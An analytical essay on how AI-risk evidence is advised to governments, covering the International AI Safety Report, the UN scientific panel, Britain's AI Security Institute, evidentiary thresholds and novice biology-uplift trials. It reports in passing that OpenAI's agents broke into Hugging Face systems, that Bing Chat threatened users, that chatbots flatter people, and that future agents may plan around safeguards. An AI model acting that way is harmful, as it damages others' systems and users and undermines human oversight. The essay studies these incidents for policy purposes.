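At a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments asked for a regular report on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and how to manage those risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, which first came out in January 2025. In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that a writing team of more than 30 people has full discretion over the content and that the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. The writers make no specific policy recommendations.

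More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an Expert Advisory Panel, who gave "technical feedback only". The writers used this feedback where they thought it appropriate. Governments therefore have much less control than in the IPCC, where their delegates negotiate the summary. The writers can work faster and include findings that a government dislikes, but a government can also disown the wording more easily because it never agreed to it.

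The UK government's July 2025 notice, *International AI Safety Report*, lists the nominees and gives them a second job, to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries. Many are officials, so a civil servant may have to promote a report whose writers rejected her comments. The 2025 list included a lawyer from the US Department of Commerce. The countries named in the 2026 edition of the report do not include the United States, although American companies develop many of the leading models.

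Readers learn little about who disagreed with whom. According to a disclaimer in the 2026 edition, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual writer. The writers consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, but a minister cannot tell how many of the experts expect each outcome. The British code for scientific committees would require the report to give the majority and minority positions, with reasons.

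Sometimes the authors agree on how to approach a question but not on the answer. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Rishi Bommasani, 2025) gives an example from the first edition. Experts largely agreed on judging an openly published model by its "marginal" risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, but they disagreed about how large that risk was.

Bengio told a meeting in February 2026 that scientists writing for policymakers should claim only things "they're totally sure about", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). By the threshold rule, a scientist who waits until she is 99 per cent sure treats a false claim as 99 times as bad as a missed danger. Bengio often warns of catastrophe, so he is unlikely to accept that ratio. The report mostly avoids the problem by hedging,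 as Betz recommends. Scientists can be sure that a dramatic acceleration is plausible without being sure that it will happen.

At the same meeting, people close to the report described it as more than an arbiter's answer. Alondra Nelson, one of its senior advisers, said each section ends with "some nods to policy" and hoped the evidence would give politicians "stronger political spines". Bengio thought a step was missing between the science and the decision, and proposed a role almost exactly like that of Pielke's honest broker. He wanted to add "scientifically grounded policy options", with scientists telling ministers their options, including doing nothing, and what would probably follow from each. "We shouldn't make those choices," he said.

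### The UN panel

The UN created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *A/RES/79/325* (2025), calls for an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, plus thematic briefs when the panel thinks them necessary. Forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the appointments balance gender and geography, according to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN’s AI modalities resolution count*. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, Inquirer Plus reported, before the General Assembly appointed the forty. Bengio co-chairs this panel too, with the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa.

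The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and had to write its own rules. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, explains why in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel worked, but richer countries strongly opposed this. The governments settled on a vague resolution and left procedure to the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs, whereas in the IPCC the member states decide such rules together. Everyone agreed to keep the technology industry's influence out, but four of the panel's forty members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

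The United Nations published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the panel's first output, on 1 July. Its disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" in which "no member is expected to endorse every single point". According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Ressa told reporters that the members wrote the report in about a month and a half. She called the findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", explaining that in a group of forty scientists "you build toward the center" and do not drift towards the most alarming claim.

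The difference between a floor and a centre can change a minister's decision, though. Suppose thirty of the forty members put the chance of some disaster at 1 per cent and ten put it at 20 per cent. The floor, which everyone can accept, is "at least 1 per cent". The average is 5.75 per cent. A government that would act at 5 per cent would act if it heard the average but not if it heard the floor. It would learn most from the split itself, which a consensus text usually leaves out.

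At the launch, a reporter from Al Jazeera asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine new models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would make its work "very politicized". The General Assembly had therefore given scientists the job of providing evidence and left governments to discuss policy at a separate Global Dialogue, which first met in Geneva the following week. Bengio's worry is reasonable, but avoiding recommendations has not kept the panel out of political disputes. The US government objected to the UN's involvement rather than to any advice, complaining that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way" and refusing to cede authority over AI to international bodies.

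The preliminary report also comes close, in places, to recommending something. It presents existing international meetings on AI as too partial, states that "more sustained processes are needed", and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option". It also names other venues and describes the UN platform as complementary to them, so it is adding an option, as an honest broker would. But an honest broker would also have mentioned the platform's drawbacks, and a UN panel has a particular reason to be careful when it calls a UN option promising.

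At the same launch, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait". The panel's warning about an "evidence dilemma", in which firm evidence may come too late to be useful, supports his position. Ressa briefly went beyond her mandate when she told journalists that if governments failed to act, they would have to take the matter to the people. She first said "this is me speaking not as a panel chair". Under the British Principles, advisers should make clear when they are speaking personally, but it is hard for an audience to keep two roles apart within one answer.

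The panel's first thematic brief, in September, concerned the July breach at Hugging Face and used stronger language. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes a panel member, Qinghua Lu, as saying "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". The news agency report, dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, understandably treated the brief as a call for action. Lu did not name a particular law or measure, but "we need to" is the language of a recommendation.

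The brief also strained Bengio's rule about certainty. In a passage quoted by Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, the experts wrote that current training "leaves open whether safeguards designed today will work" once agents can plan around them. They then wrote that, in simple terms, "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". If the question is open, nobody can yet say that the model is unravelling. The incident does show that several safeguards failed at once in one company, which is alarming without the broader claim. Oweke notes that briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, but readers who see only the headline will not know this.

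### Britain's measurer, adviser and scenarios

Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the government's science department. Its director, Adam Beaumont, described its work at the February meeting. Staff test advanced models before and after release and try to break their safeguards. They also give research grants and publish Inspect, a free software framework that other organisations use in their own tests. Some help run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report.

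This is mostly a science arbiter's work. A minister can ask whether a model helps hackers, and the institute can measure it. But someone has to decide what to measure first. Beaumont said that cybersecurity and biological capabilities stood out to him, given his background in national security, and that he was watching cybersecurity most closely. He may be right, but his answer depended partly on his earlier career. He also wants many more independent evaluators, who could correct for this by choosing other subjects.

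The prime minister has a separate AI adviser, Jade Leung. She was the institute's chief technology officer when the government appointed her in August 2025, according to the UK government's *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She reports to the prime minister and the science secretary and divides her time between Downing Street and the institute. Her remit is to help Britain lead the world in gaining the benefits of transformative AI and preparing for its effects, which is already a policy goal. She is the private kind of adviser Douglas describes, who should share the politician's values, so nobody should expect her to be neutral between leading the world in AI and avoiding it.

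One argument for the arrangement is that the prime minister hears from someone who understands the tests. But the institute's credibility depends on having no interest in the results. If a test suggested that ministers should delay something the prime minister wanted, one of the institute's senior people would also be working for the prime minister. The announcement does not explain how she would handle a disagreement or whether the public would hear about it.

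The Government Office for Science, which supports the chief scientific adviser, has taken a third approach. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written with the institute and the science department, describes five possible futures that departments can test their policies against.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Few people adopt it, and security measures contain most harms |
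| Open Frontier | The same | Adoption is wider, many jobs go, and security measures struggle |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | The economy booms, and international standards keep systems mostly secure |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Many people lose their jobs, and most of the profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | The economy grows fast, but AI systems that do not act as intended pose severe risks |

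The method dates from 2023. Officials and more than 70 experts picked five factors that were both important and uncertain, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Each factor had two extremes, which gave 32 combinations. They removed the implausible ones, and experts voted to choose five of the remaining 13. The 2026 edition separates job losses from adoption, so it has six factors.

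In Roussos's decision table, the scenarios are the columns, and departments fill in the options as rows. The officials who write the scenarios list possible futures rather than policies, so they are not honest brokers in Pielke's sense, but their work can serve a minister considering any policy. This is probably the most open of the British arrangements.

The officials give no probabilities for the five scenarios, which leaves the minister with a difficult judgement. Suppose a safeguard costs £1 billion and would prevent a loss of £10 billion, but only in the Take-Off scenario. It is worth buying if the chance of Take-Off is above 10 per cent. A minister who gives each scenario a 20 per cent chance would buy it, although the officials never suggested that the five were equally likely. She could look for policies that do reasonably well in all five, but many useful precautions help in only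 one.

Only one of the five scenarios has extremely capable AI, and it also has weak security, so a department cannot use the set directly to ask whether a safeguard would be wasted if such systems turned out to be easy to control. The officials do say that the real future may mix elements of several scenarios, and a careful department could build the missing scenario.

They also include findings that go beyond the scenarios. One is that AI could cause serious and potentially even existential harm "without government intervention". The scenarios deliberately leave out intervention by the British government so that departments can test their own. They can therefore describe what might go wrong without intervention, but they cannot show that intervening would help, though a reader could easily take the finding as evidence that it would.

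### Company heads at the Security Council

On 23 September 2026, two days after the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council. The Associated Press reported that they warned AI could be a risk to everyone. Although neither holds an official advisory post, both acted as advisers in that briefing.

Like the signers of the July letter, company heads have inside knowledge, so diplomats could usefully ask them factual questions and treat them as science arbiters on those questions. But company heads also decide which facts outsiders can check. Their answers are more believable when they hurt the person giving them. For example, OpenAI gained nothing by admitting that its agents had broken into another company's systems.

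General warnings are harder to assess. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that warnings about existential risk work as "free advertising" because they make the product look powerful to customers. But warnings also invite regulation that costs these companies money. A diplomat therefore cannot correct for self-interest by discounting every warning by the same amount. She would do better to ask whether the speaker would have given the same warning if it were false, and to look for independent tests.

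Company heads can be open issue advocates, since everyone knows whom they work for. They can hardly be honest brokers, because a full list of options would include some that might shrink or close their companies, such as making developers pay for all the harm their models do. Even if Altman and Amodei drew up such a list in good faith, the Council would need someone else to check it for gaps.

The UN panel could do only part of that checking. The General Assembly limited it to non-military matters, so its members left out military AI and autonomous weapons. These are the uses of AI that most directly concern the Security Council, which is responsible for international peace. The Council can hear about them from the people who sell the technology, but not from the UN's own scientific panel.

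### What topics, measures and wording leave out

The choice of topics in a report can narrow a minister's options before anyone recommends a policy. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition dropped these and concentrated on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly because the UN panel would cover the wider concerns. An official who reads only the newer edition will learn a lot about cyberattacks and biological weapons but will have much less reason to consider a copyright law.

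Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, offered a different starting point at the February meeting. She said that almost every policymaker she met was upset about harmful AI-generated images, and that her counterparts in southeast Asia would lose interest if the discussion became too theoretical. Her list of priorities began with these images, followed by cybersecurity. Neither list is wrong, but a government that receives the narrower report would notice the missing risks only if it already knew about them.

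Advisers' measures of AI ability can differ just as much. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. In June the Government Office for Science cited METR's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes half the time. It had reached 12 hours by February 2026. Newer models account for part of the gap, but the standard of success matters too. Both figures are accurate, but they make different policies look urgent. The first is more useful to a minister who wants to know whether an agent can run a public service unsupervised, and the second to one worried about hackers, who can keep trying. If an attack works half the time and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 97 per cent chance of at least one success.

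Salvaggio mainly objects to the wording of official definitions of AI. He compares definitions over seven years and finds that they gradually stop mentioning the people who build the systems.

| Definition | Mentions objectives that people set | Mentions that people design the system to operate as it does |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | No | No |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No | Yes |
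| UN panel, 2026 | No | No |

The UN panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this definition steers policy towards the machine and away from the company behind it. He also objects to the panel's statement that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In his account, companies strengthened the habit through training, and executives released the resulting chatbots.

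He exaggerates when he calls the responsible people effectively absent from the report. It lists the concentration of AI in a few companies among its main findings and describes design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm. A minister could find grounds there for regulating developers. But he is right about the sentence on chatbots. An official who reads that chatbots developed a bad habit may fund research into it, while one who reads that companies trained them into it may also ask what the companies should do, even though neither wording contains a recommendation. Developers do not intend everything their systems do, but the report could have said that companies built chatbots that turned out to flatter people, which is accurate and would let officials consider both responses.

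### A consensus from the researchers' own conference

Bommasani proposes NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conference, as a further adviser that would develop scientific consensus on AI policy. He argues that many people produce evidence and that the International AI Safety Report, to whose 2026 edition he contributed, gathers it well. But when he wrote, before the UN panel existed, no body was working to bring experts to agreement. NeurIPS drew more than 16,000 people in 2024, and he thinks both researchers and governments would respect a consensus formed there.

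He suggests starting with cheap trials. A standing working group could meet through the year, and the conference could invite papers that compare conflicting evidence and hold debates with surveys of researchers before and after. He deliberately chooses technical subjects as examples, such as which tests of AI models are trustworthy and how a law should decide which models it covers. President Biden's order on AI applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some researchers support such a threshold, some consider computing power a poor guide to risk, and others would combine it with other measures.

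Bommasani would let governments decide how much cost to impose on companies. This division between researchers and governments is sensible, though researchers also have to make some value judgments. A test may be trustworthy enough to trigger a closer inspection but not to justify a ban, so researchers cannot call it trustworthy without some idea of how a government will use it.

Many computer scientists would say that NeurIPS should stay out of policy. Bommasani replies that it already accepts papers on AI policy and that its scope has grown greatly since the 1980s. That is true, but a paper represents only its authors, while a consensus statement would appear to represent thousands of people who came to present their research. He accepts that researchers are deeply divided, with some expecting AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others regarding it as a normal technology. But he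 points out that climate scientists also disagreed at first, and that people who disagree can often agree on what to measure.

Industry influence is a harder problem. Bommasani acknowledges that NeurIPS depends heavily on industry money and that companies are well represented among its attendees and leaders. He thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can leave one paper to a colleague. If everyone with an interest in AI regulation stepped aside from a debate on it, much of the conference would be unable to take part.

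He also reports a criticism of the IPCC that applies to the UN panel's "floor". Scientists agree most easily on quantified expected outcomes, so seeking consensus can exclude extreme possibilities. In AI, those are the risks on which experts disagree most. The IPCC's remedies include a standard vocabulary for uncertainty and comments that record dissent. Of Bommasani's own proposals, the surveys may help most here, although he presents them as a supplement to debates. A minister could learn from them how many researchers hold each view, including the alarming ones, without the researchers having to agree.

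## How much evidence should come before a warning about AI

A minister could learn from a survey how many researchers expect AI to cause some disaster, but she would still have to decide how much evidence she needs before acting. The International AI Safety Report calls this problem the "evidence dilemma".

### The dilemma as a threshold

The first International AI Safety Report, which the UK government published in January 2025, warned that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting could leave society unprepared, and a sudden leap in what AI can do might make some risks impossible to reduce. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of acting early more strongly, saying that early rules may do harm and ineffective ones may become entrenched. They don't say whether acting too early or too late is worse. Their writing group included people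 who disagree about this, such as Stephen Casper, who wants governments to act early, and Rishi Bommasani, who has asked for strong evidence before costly rules.

A government needs an evidential threshold, which is how probable a danger has to be before it makes a rule. The same reasoning applies as for an adviser. If a needless rule would cost the country £10 billion and failing to act on a real danger would cost £40 billion, the government should act once the probability of the danger passes 20 per cent.

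That sum assumes the rule works. If the rule stops only some of the harm, so that acting on a real danger would save the country £10 billion, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well current ways of managing AI risk work in practice, so a minister can believe a warning and still doubt that the rule would help.

A government can also wait and learn. Suppose the probability of danger is 30 per cent and the rule would work. Acting now has an expected cost of £7 billion (a 70 per cent chance of wasting £10 billion), and never acting has an expected cost of £12 billion. If £1 billion of tests would settle the matter within a year, and a real danger would do £5 billion of damage in that time, testing first has an expected cost of £2.5 billion. Testing first stops being the best choice if a real danger would do more than £20 billion of damage during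 that year, half the total. People who argue about evidence and AI policy often disagree about which of these situations governments are in.

### The case for a high bar

Many of the calls for more evidence were made during the debate over SB 1047, a Californian bill meant to prevent future catastrophes from advanced AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. They acknowledged that the risks might justify such precautions, "but current evidence suggests otherwise". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote these statements in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They oppose requiring a high standard of evidence, but warn readers not to judge the other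 side by quotes out of context.

Lofgren and her colleagues also feared that the bill would damage American competitiveness. A rule made in haste may also aim at the wrong thing. Some governments decide which models to regulate by the computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers, which a rule about training doesn't measure. Bengio and colleagues point out that a major law typically takes years to pass, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month.

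Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), would require a great deal of evidence before new AI regulation. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), he welcomed Newsom's veto but worried about the hundreds of other AI bills in US state legislatures. He would depart from existing regulation only "once we understand the marginal risks of AI relative to existing computer systems". In *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, a16z says that existing criminal, civil rights and consumer law should apply to people who use AI, and that new laws should fill only proven gaps.

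Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a milder position in a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They wanted a "high evidentiary standard" for "highly committal policy", which leaves governments free to take inexpensive, reversible steps on weaker evidence. This fits the threshold rule better than Casado's view, because they demand more evidence when being wrong would do more harm.

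The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is meaningless to estimate the risk from artificial general intelligence, because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". If they are right, nobody can apply the threshold rule to that risk, since the rule requires a probability. But a government that does nothing for this reason is acting as though the probability were below its threshold.

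According to Fortune (2024), Casado said, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias," and added that people like him should have a voice in the debate but not drive it.

### The case that a high bar delays action

Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, and his co-authors David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell accept that policy needs evidence, but they argue that a government will find evidence harder to get if it insists on too much before acting.

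They begin by asking readers to guess which quotation comes from a doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", which from Lofgren's letter, and which from a 1990 paper against action on climate change. S. J. Green, who once ran research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

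The comparison shows that an industry can easily use the argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The harms of smoking were already well documented when tobacco companies were asking for more proof. Some harms from AI are also well documented, including scams and fake sexual images, but nobody has yet seen a model cause mass casualties. Lofgren may have been mistaken about the risk, but that would not make her like a tobacco lobbyist.

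Casper and colleagues make a better argument about who produces the evidence. In February 2023 Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers lost the chance to learn from it. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 NeurIPS conference. Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had company ties that it did not list, including Meta's vice-president of AI research. A note was later added to say that some affiliations were missing, but it did not name them.

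A skewed source can make the danger look larger or smaller than it is. Researchers who fear a catastrophe choose what to study, and their choices may exaggerate the danger. A company's silence about a fault more clearly makes the danger look smaller, because saying nothing usually helps the company avoid embarrassment and lawsuits.

Some evidence is missing because the event has not happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped engineers to disregard safety warnings. Nine successes are weaker evidence of safety than they seem, because even if every launch had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would be safe 39 per cent of the time.

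Casper and colleagues base their remedy on a distinction between two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, just as food regulation may ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, just as food regulation may require nutrition facts on the label. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to pass process rules at once.

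The paper lists 15 such measures. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, let independent experts do the same, report serious incidents and document how they could shut a system down. Governments would protect whistleblowers and set up institutes to study AI. By the paper's count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15, while Britain and the United States had adopted only one each, a national institute.

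Process rules do little harm if the danger turns out not to be real. Casper and colleagues say that a needless registration rule would give some companies extra paperwork. If missing a real danger would be 99 times as bad as that, then under the threshold rule the government should act on a probability of just over 1 per cent.

They also explain why companies won't produce this evidence voluntarily. Lawyers advise companies against writing down dangers, because an opponent may use the record in court. A company that investigates its own product can therefore be worse off than one that doesn't. If every company has to keep such records, and courts can compare them, careless companies look worse than careful ones.

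Casper and colleagues answer the objection that the rules would burden developers by noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding parts. This is a good answer for those three companies but does little to address the burden on smaller ones. Others fear that process rules will lead to stricter ones. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence is for. But one of their 15 measures, the court comparisons, goes beyond paperwork because it would make companies easier to sue without any further vote by lawmakers.

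### The middle position

Bommasani has since taken a position between the two camps. He accepts that evidence and consensus often emerge slowly, and wants people to pursue them "aggressively" so that governments don't make policy without scientists.

He and a larger group of researchers have proposed ways for governments to speed this up. Governments would encourage companies to test models before release and to publish the conditions of each test, such as who paid the testers and how long they had. Companies would tell both the public and officials more about their safety practices. Governments would also track harms after release and protect outside researchers who break a company's terms of service while testing its safeguards in good faith.

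Much of this overlaps with the 15 measures, although Casper and colleagues would more often require companies to do what the middle group would encourage. The middle group also wants governments to strengthen defences that would be useful even if AI never became a serious threat. Better software security, for example, would protect hospitals from human hackers, so the money would not be wasted. This is probably the easiest proposal for all sides to accept.

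Their other idea is to agree in advance what a government will do if a certain kind of evidence appears. People who disagree about whether AI will soon help novices to make weapons might still agree on what to do if it does. This works only if everyone can tell when the evidence has arrived. Anthropic has tried such commitments within its own company. Anthropic (2026) reported that the levels it had set beforehand were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models came close to some of these levels, and its staff could not tell whether the models had crossed them.

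### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Under its safety framework, as described in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and develop ways to exploit them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor the model's actions more closely.

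The statement gives no probability and means only that OpenAI could not put the chance low enough to dismiss it. If the company would dismiss a chance below 5 per cent, the statement is consistent with a chance of 6 per cent or of 90. Anyone who sets the threshold at 5 per cent treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as a false alarm. That is a sensible ratio for a company deciding whether to delay some of its own work for a few weeks. A false alarm would do much more harm if it led a minister to impose the same precautions on a whole industry, so she can't simply adopt the company's threshold and, like Jeffrey's vet, needs the probability itself.

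She could also take the phrase to mean that Astra *had* the capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted OpenAI correctly but also called "critical" a "designation", which a hurried reader could take as a firm finding. A news report that Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted on his website kept the uncertainty, saying that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the level. A minister's staff could easily drop that qualification from a one-line summary.

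The opposite mistake is to dismiss a warning as a lawyer's caution. Within 25 days of the first announcement, OpenAI had run more tests and said it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into a working attack that ran commands on the host computer. One confirmed case doesn't mean that most such warnings come true. If a company issues a warning whenever the chance is at least 5 per cent, most of its warnings could prove unfounded even if nobody made a mistake.

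When a developer says it cannot rule out a risk, this can also reflect the limits of its tests more than the danger of its model. Anthropic explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high, because making a weapon takes more than knowledge.

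AI developers often describe their safeguards as precautions. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models might help novices develop biological weapons. A company that says it is treating a model as high-risk is describing its own decision, and may privately think the danger unlikely. Anthropic acknowledged that its uncertainty was enough reason to add its own safeguards, which it could do at reasonable cost, but made "a weak external case" for government action across the industry.

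An adviser who passes on one of these statements should therefore say what it leaves out. She could ask the developer for a rough probability and for the test result that would have let it rule out the danger. If the developer can't name such a result, the minister should know that before relying on the warning.

### Results that expire, and data that outsiders cannot see

Evidence about AI goes out of date quickly. Work on the first International AI Safety Report ended on 5 December 2024. Before the report came out in January, OpenAI announced results from a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. He had to add a note saying that AI had gained capabilities since the report was written. Anthropic had a similar problem with a long laboratory trial of whether AI helps people with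 biological work. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A finding that AI models cannot do something dangerous goes out of date sooner than a finding that they can. If testers show that a model can write a working attack, that remains true of the model, and its successors can probably do it too. A finding that no model can do it may hold only until the next release. An adviser who says "current systems cannot do this" should say when the tests were done and which models were tested.

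Developers also hold much of the data, and sometimes even they learn of a problem late. OpenAI did not know that its agents had broken into Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). A rule requiring companies to report incidents would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not yet know of the break-in, but a rule requiring them to monitor their agents might have. One of the models involved was unreleased, so outsiders could not have tested it.

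How much a minister should infer from silence depends on how likely a real danger is to come to light. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that some danger is real, and a year passes with no public sign of it. If a real danger would have come to light within the year nine times out of ten, her estimate should fall to about 4 per cent. If it would have come to light only three times out of ten, because companies hold the evidence, her estimate should fall only to 23 per cent. If her threshold for acting is 20 per cent, she should act only in the second case. This is probably the best argument for the disclosure rules that Casper and colleagues want, since they would make silence more informative.

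Preprints made up about two-fifths of the research articles cited in public comments to American regulators. The International AI Safety Report does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. According to Bommasani, its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it describes its methods and limitations. Health officials have an agreed system, called GRADE, for scoring the strength of studies, but AI policy has nothing so well established. Peer review is slow compared with the technology, and NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025. A minister who waits for reviewers to approve a result may find that it describes a model nobody uses any more. It would be better for an expert to check the few preprints that matter most to the decision.

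### What evidence could settle

Some of these disagreements are about facts, and researchers could settle them at least partly. Others are about how to compare one kind of loss with another.

| Disagreement | Kind | What would support waiting | What would support acting sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much danger does AI add? | Fact | Novices with AI do no better in trials than novices with a search engine | They do much better, or investigators trace a serious attack to AI help |
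| Will firm evidence arrive in time? | Fact | Small incidents reveal each problem well before serious harm | Serious harm occurs that no test had predicted |
| Would the rule work? | Fact | Companies comply but incidents continue at the same rate | Incidents fall among the companies that the rule covers |
| How expensive are disclosure rules? | Fact about costs | Small developers give up or delay useful products | Companies comply with little trouble |
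| How much worse is a missed danger than a needless rule? | Value | None | None |

The last disagreement is over how many lost jobs are worth a small reduction in the chance of a disaster, and the other disagreements partly hide it. Lofgren and her colleagues worried about American competitiveness, while Casper and colleagues consider the cost of extra paperwork negligible beside the risks. They were discussing different rules, and much of the gap between them would close if both sides estimated the costs of the same rule. But two people could agree on every figure and still disagree about that tradeoff.

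Each side could say now which result would change its mind. Casado's condition is that people understand the marginal risk, so he could describe a trial that would satisfy him and how large a difference it would have to show. Casper and colleagues could say how much useless paperwork would persuade them that a reporting rule had failed. By early 2025, Europe had adopted far more of their measures than Britain or the United States, so researchers could compare how soon regulators in each place learned of the same incident and how much companies spent reporting it.

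## One AI-risk briefing written in each role

Researchers have run a large trial on one of these factual disagreements, how much danger AI adds. Advisers could use its results in very different ways. Suppose that in November 2026 a minister asks whether current AI models make it materially easier for untrained people to do dangerous biology, and whether the government should act before the next major model comes out. The evidence below is real, but the six briefings are invented.

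### The evidence

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines "uplift" as a change in human capability or performance that results from access to AI. The best evidence on uplift in a laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research nonprofit Active Site. In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to teach themselves low-risk tasks that together stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

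Nine people completed the three core tasks, four with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. But the trial could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the number succeeding from 7 in 100 to about 12.

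After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The AI group had done slightly better on four of the five. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. At that interval, if 7 untrained people in 100 succeed with the internet alone, between 5 and 16 would succeed with both the internet and AI.

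Hong and colleagues warn against treating this as a worst-case estimate, because more skilled users might get more out of the models than the participants did. But the participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as someone making a real attempt would. Sentinel Bio, a charity, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, helped fund the trial. Each had a representative on its advisory board but no authority over the trial's design.

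Several other studies and assessments bear on the minister's question. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a screen. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports a finding by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic has assessed its own models, and Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by another developer. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the conversations Active Site's participants had with the models.

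| Evidence | Who did the work | Conclusion | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | Scale AI, the nonprofit SecureBio and two universities | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87) | Nobody did any laboratory work, and the models dated from 2025 |
| AI Security Institute, December 2025 | The British government | Major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria | Whether a novice could carry them out |
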